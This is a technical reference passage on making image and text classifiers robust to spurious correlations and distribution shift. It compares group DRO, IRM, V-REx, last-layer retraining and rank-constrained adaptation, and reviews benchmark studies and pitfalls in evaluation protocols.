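Suppose all four Waterbirds groups start with a weight of 0.25, and their losses are 0.1 for landbirds on land, 0.6 for landbirds on water, 1.5 for waterbirds on land and 0.3 for waterbirds on water. With η = 0.01, one update multiplies the weight of waterbirds on land by exp(0.015) = 1.015. Dividing by the sum of the four updated weights then gives 0.252. If the losses stayed the same for 100 updates, the weight of waterbirds on land would reach 0.51, and that of landbirds on land would fall to 0.13. In practice the model improves on the heavily weighted group, which slows the change.

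Group DRO has little effect if the network can fit every training example, because every group's training loss is then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent this by either strongly penalizing large weights or stopping training early. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
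| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The same restrictions made ERM worse. When a network can't fit every example, ERM sacrifices accuracy on the smallest group because errors there raise the average loss least. Sagawa and colleagues also added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group, to allow for small groups doing worse on new data than in training. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised the strong-penalty result on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

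Yadav and colleagues later kept the objective but held the group weights equal for the first two passes through the data. Without this warm-up, accuracy on the worst group fell by 4.8 points.

The guarantee covers any mixture of the training groups, because no mixture can have a higher average loss than its worst group. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, point out that such a mixture can be far from the training data by the usual distance measures, so methods that protect only against small shifts would not cover it. But the guarantee doesn't extend to changes within a group or to unlabelled groups.

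Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, make the second point precise. They prove that for at least one group in any set of two or more, omitting the group gives an incomplete problem where either ERM is already a solution or some solution does worse than ERM on the omitted group. Protecting the known groups can therefore worsen performance on an unknown one, though the result doesn't imply that every omission is harmful.

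### Invariant risk minimisation

The choice of groups matters as much as the objective. Suppose an engineer working with Colored MNIST has no record of colour and uses the two training environments as groups. A classifier that uses colour has an error of 20% in one environment and 10% in the other, while one that uses shape has an error of at least 25% in both. Group DRO minimises the worst group's error, so it selects the classifier that uses colour. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that group DRO's accuracy was only 22.3% on the reversed test data.

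Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to learn from the difference between the environments, as anchor regression does. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation of the input on which the same final classifier is the best possible one in every environment. Finding one exactly is difficult, so their practical version adds a penalty to the loss. If f is the model and R_e its loss in environment e, the objective is

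Σ [R_e(f) + λ (dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)²],

with the sum running over environments. The derivative measures whether scaling all the model's predictions up or down would reduce the loss in that environment. If it would, the model is not the best fit there and pays a penalty.

Their regression example from the beginning of this reference shows how the penalty works. X₁ is a cause of Y, X₂ is an effect, and σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Predicting Y as 0.96X₂ gives errors of only 0.95 and 0.99, but the derivatives are +0.31 and −1.23, so the predictions are slightly too large in the first environment and too small in the second. Predicting Y as X₁ gives much larger errors, 10 and 20, but both derivatives are zero. The only other linear predictor with no penalty in either environment always predicts zero, and its error is twice as high. A large enough λ therefore leads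 to X₁.

On the reversed Colored MNIST test, IRM scored 66.9%, ERM scored 17.1%, and a model trained on uncoloured digits scored 73.0%. However, Arjovsky and colleagues' settings may have depended on knowledge of the test data. The paper on risk extrapolation reused those settings and marks some of its results as tuned on the test set. In DomainBed, a set of benchmarks that can be run without such knowledge, IRM scored 51.8% on Colored MNIST and ERM scored 52.0%.

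### Variance risk extrapolation

Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) uses a simpler penalty, the variance of the losses across environments:

Σ R_e(f) + β · variance of the R_e(f).

If the losses are error rates, the colour classifier's errors of 0.20 and 0.10 add up to 0.30 and have a variance of 0.0025. The shape classifier's errors are both 0.25, so they add up to 0.50 and have zero variance. The shape classifier therefore has the lower V-REx objective when β exceeds 80.

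The word "extrapolation" refers to a related version that uses the worst weighted sum of the losses, as group DRO does, but allows negative weights. Weights of 2 and −1 give the colour classifier an error of 2 × 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.30, which is its error in an unseen environment where colour and label don't match in 30% of images. The shape classifier's error is still 0.25, which is now the lower of the two. This works because a fixed model's loss changes linearly with the mixture of environments, even beyond the range of the training data.

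V-REx scored 68.7% on the reversed Colored MNIST test, close to IRM. It did better than IRM, though not reliably, when the researchers also changed the mix of digits or shades between the training environments. When these changes were large, V-REx beat chance in 2 to 24% of trials with randomly chosen settings, while IRM never did.

Equal losses are the wrong goal when some environments are harder than others. In the regression example, the predictor X₁ has errors of 10 and 20 because Y is noisier in the second environment. The variance of these errors is 25, whereas the errors of 0.96X₂ are almost equal. V-REx would therefore favour the spurious feature, while IRM would reject it. This is consistent with the paper's experiments, in which V-REx did poorly on tasks where the noise varied. In a hospital network, one site might have blurrier scans, and V-REx could equalise the losses by making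 the model worse at the other sites.

### How the penalties fail

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that the practical version of IRM can miss an invariant feature even on very simple problems, and then do worse than ERM in new environments. This is partly because the penalty tests only a linear adjustment of the model's output. They also find that IRM is extremely sensitive to which examples are sampled.

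A more basic problem is that several unstable cues can combine into a feature that looks stable. Rosenfeld and colleagues study data with core features and d spurious cues whose average values vary by environment. In the linear case, they prove that IRM finds the best model that uses only core features if there are more than d training environments, apart from some degenerate cases. With d or fewer environments, if the vectors of cue averages are linearly independent, another model satisfies IRM's condition while using the spurious cues, and its training loss is lower than that of the best core-feature model.

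IRM can fail to remove spurious cues when it has too few environments. Suppose two cues each have variance 1, and for the label +1 they average 1 and 0.5 in the first environment and 0.5 and 1 in the second. Each cue is unstable, but their sum has the same variance in both environments and always averages 1.5. IRM can therefore keep the sum, which will mislead the model if both cues reverse. A third environment where both cues average 1 would show that the sum is unstable, because it would average 2 there. Real images may contain hundreds of unstable cues, but few datasets come from hundreds of environments.

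When the representation can be nonlinear, Rosenfeld and colleagues' argument no longer depends on counting environments. They construct a model that uses only the core features for inputs whose cues look like those of a training environment, and all features, as ERM would, for other inputs. Almost all the training data fall in the first group, so the penalty is tiny.

The theorem's conditions concern how far apart the environments are. With 100 cues, each with variance 1, a typical example lies about 10 units from its environment's average. With five training environments, the constructed model can ignore the cues on all but about four in a million training examples. If a new environment's average is at least 34 units from that of every training environment, the model matches ERM on about 95% of the new examples.

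For the model's error to exceed 92%, the cue weights that ERM learns must also suit every training environment reasonably well, the new averages must be a reversed combination of the training averages, and the reversal must be strong enough to outweigh the core features. An exact mirror image of one training environment is not far enough away, because the training examples with the opposite label already have similar cues.

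The theorem proves that such a model exists and that it receives nearly the same penalty as a good one. It doesn't prove that training would find this model, and training a real network may well produce something simpler. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the argument to penalties like that of V-REx. They add that if the training environments were varied enough to rule out this kind of model, one could expect ERM or group DRO to do just as well. The penalties are therefore least dependable under large, unfamiliar shifts, which are the ones they were designed to handle.

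### Retraining the last layer

The methods so far are meant to stop a network from learning the cue. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) instead leaves the initial training unrestricted and corrects the network afterward. The engineer trains the network by ERM, freezes every layer except the last, and fits a new last layer on a small balanced dataset. In Waterbirds, the validation set has 133 images in each of its two smallest groups, so a balanced set contains 4 × 133 = 532 images.

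The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features from the layer before. Retraining that layer can change the weights but can't create a feature. On Waterbirds, retraining raises worst-group accuracy from about 71% to 92%, so the frozen network must already have represented what distinguishes the birds. ERM had merely given too much weight to the background. The single-cue Gaussian example works the same way. The model computes c + 4s, and refitting it on data where the cue is right as often as wrong gives the cue a weight of zero, which returns accuracy to 84.1% under any shift in the cue.

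This doesn't show that ERM learned the core features from the bird pictures, because the network had already trained on ImageNet and may have learned them there. The method also depends on the core and background features remaining separate. In the feature-contamination example, one unit added a core feature to a background feature and stopped firing when the background changed. If the whole layer consisted of such units, no choice of last-layer weights could recover the core feature.

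### Using earlier layers

Retraining only the last layer is not always sufficient. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) fitted a linear classifier to each layer of a frozen network and found that an earlier layer often gave better results than the layer just before the output. With plenty of shifted data for fitting, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat last-layer retraining by 16.8 points on Colored MNIST and by 6.3 on MultiCelebA, a version of CelebA with several spurious attributes. For vision transformers, the differences ranged from −0.2 to 1.3 points on the three datasets tested.

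On Waterbirds, earlier layers offered almost no advantage when shifted data were plentiful (94.0% against 93.9%). With at most 3% of the shifted data, the gain from earlier layers was 5.7 points on Waterbirds and 27.0 on MultiCelebA.

Uselis and Oh also fitted the classifiers on the original training data alone. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

| Dataset | Last layer refitted | Best earlier layer |
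|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | 20.8% | 46.0% |

Although this setting is called "zero-shot", the layer was still chosen using shifted validation data, and the best layer varied by dataset. An engineer with no shifted data wouldn't know which layer to pick, but the next-to-last candidate layer would be a reasonable guess, since it beat the usual layer on all three datasets.

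To find out why earlier layers do better, Uselis and Oh compared the average squared distance between training and test examples in each group with the average squared distance between training examples in that group. Their sensitivity score is the first divided by the second, minus 1, so zero means that test examples are no further from the training examples than the training examples are from one another. For minority groups in CelebA and MultiCelebA, the score was much higher in the last representation than in earlier ones. A likely explanation is that the later layers memorise the few minority examples in the training data, so their representations of new examples from the same group are further from those of the training examples.

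### Rank-constrained adaptation

Last-layer retraining normally needs group labels to build its balanced dataset. Gourabathina and colleagues use the model's own errors instead, in a method called MARLA. They train a network on 80% of the training data and run it on the other 20%. If it gives the correct label of example i a probability pᵢ, that example gets a weight proportional to

exp(γ(1 − pᵢ)).

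With γ = 4, an example whose correct label has a probability of 0.10 gets about 30 times the weight of one at 0.95. The method then finds the k directions in which the network's features vary most across the weighted examples. It leaves the original classifier in place and adds a correction that can use only those directions:

new scores = old scores + AᵀVᵀz.

Here z is the network's representation of the input, V contains the k directions, and training adjusts only A. With two classes and k = 10, A has 20 numbers, compared with about 4,000 in the last layer of a ResNet-50.

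The table shows results without group labels for training or for choosing settings.

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, MARLA | Average, ERM | Average, MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 90.1% | 84.1% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 82.8% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 63.2% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 91.4% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 69.7% | 81.0% | 81.2% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 41.7% | 75.3% | 88.6% | 79.6% |
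| MIMIC-IV (intensive care) | 72.1% | 78.2% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| GRACE (heart patients) | 93.3% | 94.2% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

Worst-group accuracy improved on every dataset, though average accuracy on the chest X-rays fell by 9 points. The restriction to a few directions seems to matter. When Gourabathina and colleagues retrained the whole last layer instead, worst-group accuracy was 82.0% on Waterbirds and 56.4% on the X-rays. An unrestricted layer can change in ways unrelated to the errors, and it has many more weights that can fit individual examples.

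The correction also needs enough directions. In a synthetic task with K minority groups, each requiring a different direction, worst-group accuracy recovered only when the number of directions, k, reached K. Choosing the directions by ordinary variation, without the weights, didn't help at any k because the majority group dominated.

MARLA can treat a mislabeled example as a model failure, since the model assigns the recorded label a low probability in both cases. Like last-layer retraining, it can't recover a feature that the network never represented. And like the methods that look for cues in a model's errors, it can't correct for a cue that never failed in the data held out for adaptation.

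## Checking whether a removal method worked

A removal method can appear to work because it had a better network, more tuning or a luckier seed than its rival. The following protocol helps to rule out these explanations:

1. Before training, write down which shifts and groups to test, which measures to report, and how to choose settings and stopping points.
2. Train an ERM baseline with the same network, pretraining, image augmentation and number of tuning trials as the removal method. Train a second baseline that balances the classes.
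3. Choose the settings without using data from the test shift.
4. Report average accuracy as well as worst-group accuracy.
5. Repeat everything, including the tuning, with several random seeds.
6. Test at levels of the shift harsher than those in the tuning data.

The last step matters because the setting that works best under a mild shift can be useless under a severe one. In the Gaussian example, the cue weight that gave the highest accuracy when the cue lost half its strength was less accurate than guessing when the cue reversed. The test should also include mild shifts, since training on strongly rotated digits could reduce accuracy on slightly rotated ones.

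Published comparisons don't always follow the second step. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) takes results for competing methods from the original papers where it can, so differences in training code or tuning effort may explain part of any gap. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also uses published numbers, but it sorts its eight baselines by how much group information they need and gives any baseline it has to run itself the same tuning budget as its own method.

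### Tuning on the test shift

In the Gaussian example, choosing among the same candidate models by their accuracy on the reversed data instead of on familiar data raises accuracy under the reversal by 75 points. A comparison that tunes a new method on the test shift but tunes ERM on familiar data could therefore show a large improvement even if the new method does nothing.

Chance also inflates the result. Suppose 16 settings all have a true accuracy of 80% on the worst group, and the researcher measures each on 200 examples. If their errors are independent, the best of the 16 will appear about 85% accurate. Fresh test data would remove this error, but the researcher would still have the advantage of having seen which way the cue shifts.

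*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced DomainBed, compares three rules for choosing a method's settings. The first uses held-out examples from the training environments. The second leaves out one training environment at a time and picks the settings that do best on the one left out. The third uses data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this valid benchmarking, so they allowed each algorithm only 20 evaluations on that environment, one per setting, with no early stopping. They also argue that a method is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings.

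Selecting models by their accuracy on validation data from the training environments can make a good removal method look bad. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) points out that the spurious cue usually still predicts the label in this data, so the selection favours models that use the cue. Holding out whole training environments for validation helps only if the cue's relationship to the label varies between them.

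### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested nine algorithms, including ERM, group DRO and IRM, on seven image datasets. They tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and test environment, then repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits. This took 45,900 trained networks. They also compared their ERM models with the best published results:

| Dataset | Best published result | Tuned ERM |
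|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| PACS | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Office-Home | 65.5% | 67.5% |

Most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used ResNet-18, while the new ERM models used the larger ResNet-50, so this table is not a like-for-like comparison. It does show that a bigger network and careful training could outweigh the gains reported for specialised methods. When all nine algorithms ran under the same conditions, ERM still matched the specialised methods.

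The result is limited evidence about spurious cues, because in six of the seven datasets the environments differ in how the images look but probably not in how an image relates to its label. Only Colored MNIST changes that relation. On that dataset, ERM and IRM both averaged about 52% accuracy over three test environments, well below what is possible from shape alone, so neither had learned to ignore colour.

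### Change is Hard

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They tried 16 random settings per algorithm and reran the best with three seeds. The table gives worst-group accuracy when neither the training nor the validation data had group labels, so methods that need groups used the classes instead. LfF gives more weight to examples that are hard for a deliberately biased network. Living17 tests animal classes on varieties absent from training.

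| Method | Average, 12 datasets | Waterbirds | CheXpert | Living17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.9% | 69.1% | 41.7% | 27.7% |
| Class resampling | 64.3% | 70.0% | 74.3% | 31.4% |
| Group DRO | 64.5% | 73.1% | 74.7% | 31.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 66.2% | 89.0% | 75.8% | 26.3% |
| LfF | 52.9% | 75.0% | 13.7% | 26.4% |

The benefit of balancing the data used to train the final classifier depended on the type of shift. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points where spurious correlation was the main problem and by 11.9 points where some classes were rare. It made no difference where some attributes were rare, and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points where the test data contained attributes absent from training.

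The CheXpert column shows why the protocol needs a class-balanced baseline. On this dataset, class resampling raised worst-group accuracy almost as much as MARLA, the rank-constrained correction. Most of MARLA's improvement there may therefore have come from correcting class imbalance.

Detecting small differences between methods requires more seeds. ERM's score on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 4.7 points across three runs, which gives its average a standard error of about 2.7. Class resampling's 0.9-point lead is well within that error. The standard error understates the uncertainty, because Yang and colleagues searched for settings only once, whereas the DomainBed study repeated the search.

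The stopping rule often mattered more than the method. On six of the datasets, Yang and colleagues compared several rules with an oracle that stopped each model at its best worst-group test accuracy. Stopping at the highest overall accuracy left worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the oracle's on average, and 30.9 points below on CheXpert. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy left it 1.8 points below on average. The 13-point difference between these rules is about twice the gap between ERM and last-layer retraining in the table above.

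Worst-class accuracy is a poor guide when the cue fails equally often in both classes. If the cue matches the label in 98% of each class, a model that uses only the cue scores 98% on both, even though it misclassifies every example where the cue and label disagree. Choosing the model with the highest worst-class accuracy would therefore favor this model over one that uses only the core features and has 90% accuracy.

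Worst-group accuracy is also not a sufficient measure of success. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision for a class is the share of a model's predictions of that class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share across classes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model finds 30 of them and raises 20 false alarms, and another finds 45 and raises 190 false alarms. If the groups are sick and healthy patients, the second model has higher worst-group accuracy (80% versus 60%), but only 19% of its alarms are correct, compared with 60% for the first. A hospital might reasonably prefer the first model.

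### Several shifts at once

Real shifts often occur together, as when a new hospital has both a different scanner and different patients. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test datasets, using over 100,000 models. In 165 of the pairs, the study controlled the shift by choosing which labelled attributes, such as colour or size, appeared together in training. An attribute could be spuriously correlated with the label, or some of its values could be rare or missing. The study created these shifts both separately and together, and always tested on data in which every combination of attribute values was equally common. The other three pairs came from real-world datasets, including camera traps and Camelyon17.

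Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones. The exception was spurious correlation, the hardest single shift, which became hardly any harder when combined with others. One likely reason is that accuracy was already low. If a model classifies shapes by colour and the test pairs every colour equally often with every shape, its accuracy is already no better than chance, and an unfamiliar background can't lower it much further.

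Jeon and colleagues also found that methods which helped with one shift tended to help with others, and that simple augmentation, such as random crops and colour changes, did best overall. The table gives average accuracy. Models labelled "pretrained" started from ImageNet weights.

| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Real-world, from scratch | Real-world, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
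| ResNet-18 with ERM | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Augmentation (average of four) | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| Methods for unseen domains (average of four) | 63.2% | 80.7% | 53.4% | 67.8% |
| Group DRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |

The evidence for augmentation is strong on the controlled data but weaker on the real-world data, where all four augmentation methods did worse than plain ResNet-18 without pretraining. With pretraining, their lead over the methods for unseen domains is smaller than the standard error of either average. Pretraining added 19 points to ResNet-18 on the controlled data, far more than any method in the table, so a comparison in which only one side is pretrained can't show whether the removal method helped.

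The controlled training sets were also small, with 49 to 1,600 images. For spurious correlations, about 1% of the examples were counterexamples, so a set of 65 images contained about one at most. The validation data had the same distribution as the training data, so validation accuracy could hardly show whether a model relied on the cue. Augmentation raised accuracy even when training and test data had the same distribution, so some of its apparent robustness comes from better learning from few images. Subtracting the accuracy gain without a shift from the gain with a shift would show how much of the improvement is robustness to the shift.

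Even in this study, Jeon and colleagues selected one setting by test performance: they gave vision-language models several prompts and reported the best result. On one set of drawn shapes, LLaVA-1.5 scored between 49% and 86% depending on the prompt. An engineer should fix the prompt before testing, like any other setting.

### Correction with very few counterexamples

An April 2026 study by Delzer and Bender tested removal methods under harsher conditions. They used nine versions of five image datasets, which included synthetic squares, faces, tumour tissue and ovarian follicles. In eight versions, each minority group had 8 of the 800 training images and 2 of the 200 validation images. They trained one ResNet-18 from random weights on each version, then applied five corrections to it.

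Last-layer retraining and group DRO were two of these. Two others, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, estimate the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC removes that direction, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it. The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), edits images until the network's prediction changes. If a teacher judges that the true label has not changed, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

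The table averages the results over all nine versions. All methods except CFKD had the true group labels.

| Method | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Last-layer retraining did poorly mainly because it had little to learn from. In most versions, the balanced set contained 32 images from the original training data, and the network already classified nearly all of them correctly. The loss was close to zero, so the weights barely changed. The follicle data had 93 images per group, and the network still made mistakes on them. Retraining on that data raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%. The method normally uses held-out data, but Delzer and Bender did not provide any,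 so that every method had the same images. Group DRO had a similar problem because they applied it to a network that had already fitted most of the training data.

With two minority groups, the validation set contained only four counterexamples, so chance largely determined which settings were chosen. A model that is right half the time on such images has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. In a search over 50 such models with independent errors, the chance that at least one does so is 96%. The ClArC methods needed large searches and were affected most. On the follicle data, the search selected a P-ClArC model with 76.6% accuracy, although a different way of calculating the cue's direction would have given 81.1%.

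Wrong group labels made the problem worse. When the labels came from SpRAy instead, they were usable for only five of the nine versions. With these labels, RR-ClArC's accuracy on the follicle data fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's accuracy.

CFKD came first on six of the nine versions, but its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, an advantage the other methods did not have. An engineer with such a network could simply deploy it, so in practice a human expert would do the teaching. The result is best read as evidence that expert judgement of edited images can help when counterexamples are scarce. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so an independent replication would be valuable. On one version of the tumour data, CFKD left average group accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the reason.

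### When adversarial training adds reliance on a cue

A fix for one weakness can make another worse. Adversarial training adds tiny changes to the training images, chosen to cause mistakes, to protect the model against attackers who make such changes. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) evaluated 20 adversarially trained models on five benchmarks and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary models did.

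A model can limit an attack by spreading its weight over more features, including spurious cues. Suppose a core feature and a spurious cue both equal 1 for some example. The score is 1 whether the model puts a weight of 1 on the core feature alone or 0.5 on each. An attacker who can change the input by a total length of ε (an ℓ₂ limit) lowers the score by ε in the first case but by only 0.71ε in the second, so using the cue makes the model harder to attack.

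If the attacker can instead change every feature by up to ε (an ℓ∞ limit), both scores fall by ε, so spreading the weight doesn't help. But if the cue is twice as large, a weight of 0.5 on the cue alone gives the same score and loses only 0.5ε. Moayeri and colleagues likewise found that ℓ∞ training increases reliance on the cue in their linear model only when the cue has the larger scale.

Wang, Pan and Wang (January 2026) found in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* that training on adversarially perturbed data can also reduce reliance on a cue. They studied a linear classifier with one core feature and one cue. To keep the mathematics manageable, they perturbed the data only once, using a classifier fitted to clean data, and fitted a second classifier to the perturbed data. They compared the two classifiers on balanced test data.

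When the spurious cue nearly always matched the label and separated the classes more easily than the core feature did, both ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ perturbations could lower accuracy. When the correlation was moderate, ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy across a wide range of conditions. They could also help under a strong correlation if the core feature separated the classes more easily than the cue did. The ℓ₂ perturbations did not consistently improve accuracy.

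The strength of the correlation matters, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that for the label +1 the core feature averages 1, while the cue averages 2 when it matches the label and −2 when it doesn't. The cue's average is then 1.8 if it matches 95% of the time and 0.8 if it matches 70% of the time. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1 lowers each average by 0.1. The core feature loses 10% of its signal, while the cue loses 6% at the 95% match rate, which makes it relatively more attractive, but 13% at the 70% rate.

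Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern with full adversarial training, but only on synthetic data with two features. Engineers can't yet use the theory to predict the side effect in real images, because it is difficult to measure how easily each feature separates the classes. A team that adds adversarial training for security should rerun its worst-group test afterwards.

### Why the comparisons disagree

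DomainBed found little benefit from specialised methods, while *Change is Hard* found gains of several points. The type of shift explains much of this difference. DomainBed mostly tests models on new styles and places, and the rebalancing methods in *Change is Hard* also did not help when the test data contained unfamiliar attributes. The two also measure success differently. DomainBed reports average accuracy in a new environment, which would not show a gain confined to a small group.

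The claims "ERM is hard to beat" and "augmentation does best" seem to conflict partly because the papers use "ERM" differently. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every algorithm random crops, flips and colour changes on all but the digit datasets, so their ERM baseline already included augmentation. Jeon and colleagues counted augmentation as a separate method.

Researchers disagree more substantially about whether gains on one shift carry over to another. Jeon and colleagues found that they did, but Yang and colleagues found that they did not. Gains from augmentation probably carry over better than gains from rebalancing, because augmentation improves learning in general, while rebalancing corrects a particular imbalance and has nothing to correct when an attribute is missing altogether. A rebalancing method that passed a test for one shift may therefore not help with another.

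Last-layer retraining had the highest average in *Change is Hard* and the lowest of the five corrections in the 2026 study. Differences in severity and the amount of data can plausibly explain most of that reversal. The smallest group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, has 56 images, while Delzer and Bender had only eight per minority group and also had to reuse training images.

The selection rule could account for differences as large as any of these, but its exact contribution is unknown because the studies also differ in networks, pretraining and datasets. An experiment on one dataset could separate the causes by giving ERM and each removal method the same pretrained network, then independently varying the number of counterexamples, the severity of the test shift and the selection rule. If changing only the selection rule changed the ranking of the methods, the rule would be responsible.
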